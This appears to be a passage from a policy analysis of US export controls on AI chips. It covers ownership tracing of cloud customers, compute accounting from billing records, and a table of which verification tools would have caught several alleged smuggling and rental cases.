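The seller compares these names with the Entity List and several other US blacklists. It also has to trace the customer's owners, because a front company may not disclose them. Suppose a Singaporean cloud company belongs to a holding company in the British Virgin Islands. The seller has to find out who owns the holding company, and keep going up the chain until it reaches the people or government in control. Commercial databases speed this up by combining company filings from many countries, but they can't identify owners who don't appear in any filing.

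BIS also tells sellers to look for warning signs, such as an order that is too large for the buyer's business. A seller that sees one must ask questions, and it can't protect itself by telling its sales staff to avoid the subject. But a seller that investigates thoroughly may lose a customer, so Avellar and Grunewald suggest that independent auditors review the checks, and that BIS use shipping records to find large buyers whose sellers never filed a report.

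### Finding the user

A cloud provider can check a customer's owners in the same way, but it also has to measure how much compute the customer gets. Avellar and Grunewald give a formula for the number of operations:

Compute used = peak operations per second × share of peak achieved × seconds × number of chips

A customer that ran 2,000 H100s for 30 days at 40% of their peak speed would perform about 2 × 10^24 operations, a fifth of the number used to train Meituan's LongCat-2.0. Providers already record how many chips each customer rents and for how long, because they need those records for billing.

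A Chinese company could rent 600 H100s from each of five unrelated providers and stay below the November 2026 rule's threshold of about 758 at all of them. It couldn't easily link the chips for one large training run, but it could use them for experiments or to serve customers. Catching this would require providers to share information, as banks do to detect fraud.

Sharing records of a customer's compute use can reveal when the customer is training a new model and how large the model might be, which its competitors would like to know. The records don't have to include prompts or data, and limiting the checks to large customers would spare most businesses and universities. Small cloud companies would find the paperwork hardest, since they have fewer customers to spread the cost over.

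Billing records also don't show what the chips were doing, so BIS couldn't use them to check whether a customer was staying within the exception for recommender systems.

### What each tool would have caught

The table assumes that the tools had been in place and that officials followed up on missing chips.

| Loss | Location checks | Ownership checks | Records of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Super Micro servers sent to China | Yes, because the dummies could not reply | Doubtful, since insiders allegedly took part | No |
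| Chips missing from Megaspeed | Yes, if they were in China | Probably, because its owners were unclear | No |
| Chips bought by Hao Global | Only after someone should have installed them | Yes, because it had almost no assets | No |
| Servers seized in Malaysia in October 2026 | No, because they were in transit | Possibly | No |
| Chips rented in Johor | No | Not if the data center's owner was lawful | Yes |
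| Huawei dies made by TSMC | No | Yes, if TSMC had traced the front companies | No |

Location checks would have helped most with the two largest alleged smuggling schemes. But Nvidia's current software would have missed any Hopper chips in those schemes, and the smugglers might have changed their methods if they had expected the checks. Location checks don't help with rented chips, because those chips are where their owners say they are.

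Neither method addresses memory. Samsung's rush of shipments before the December 2024 deadline was legal, and a memory stack has no cryptographic key to sign a challenge. By the Institute for Progress's estimates, more than half of China's compute comes from domestic chips and legal purchases, which tracking would not affect.

The tools would also do little about chips already in China, because the chips' owners would have to install the software and have strong reasons not to.
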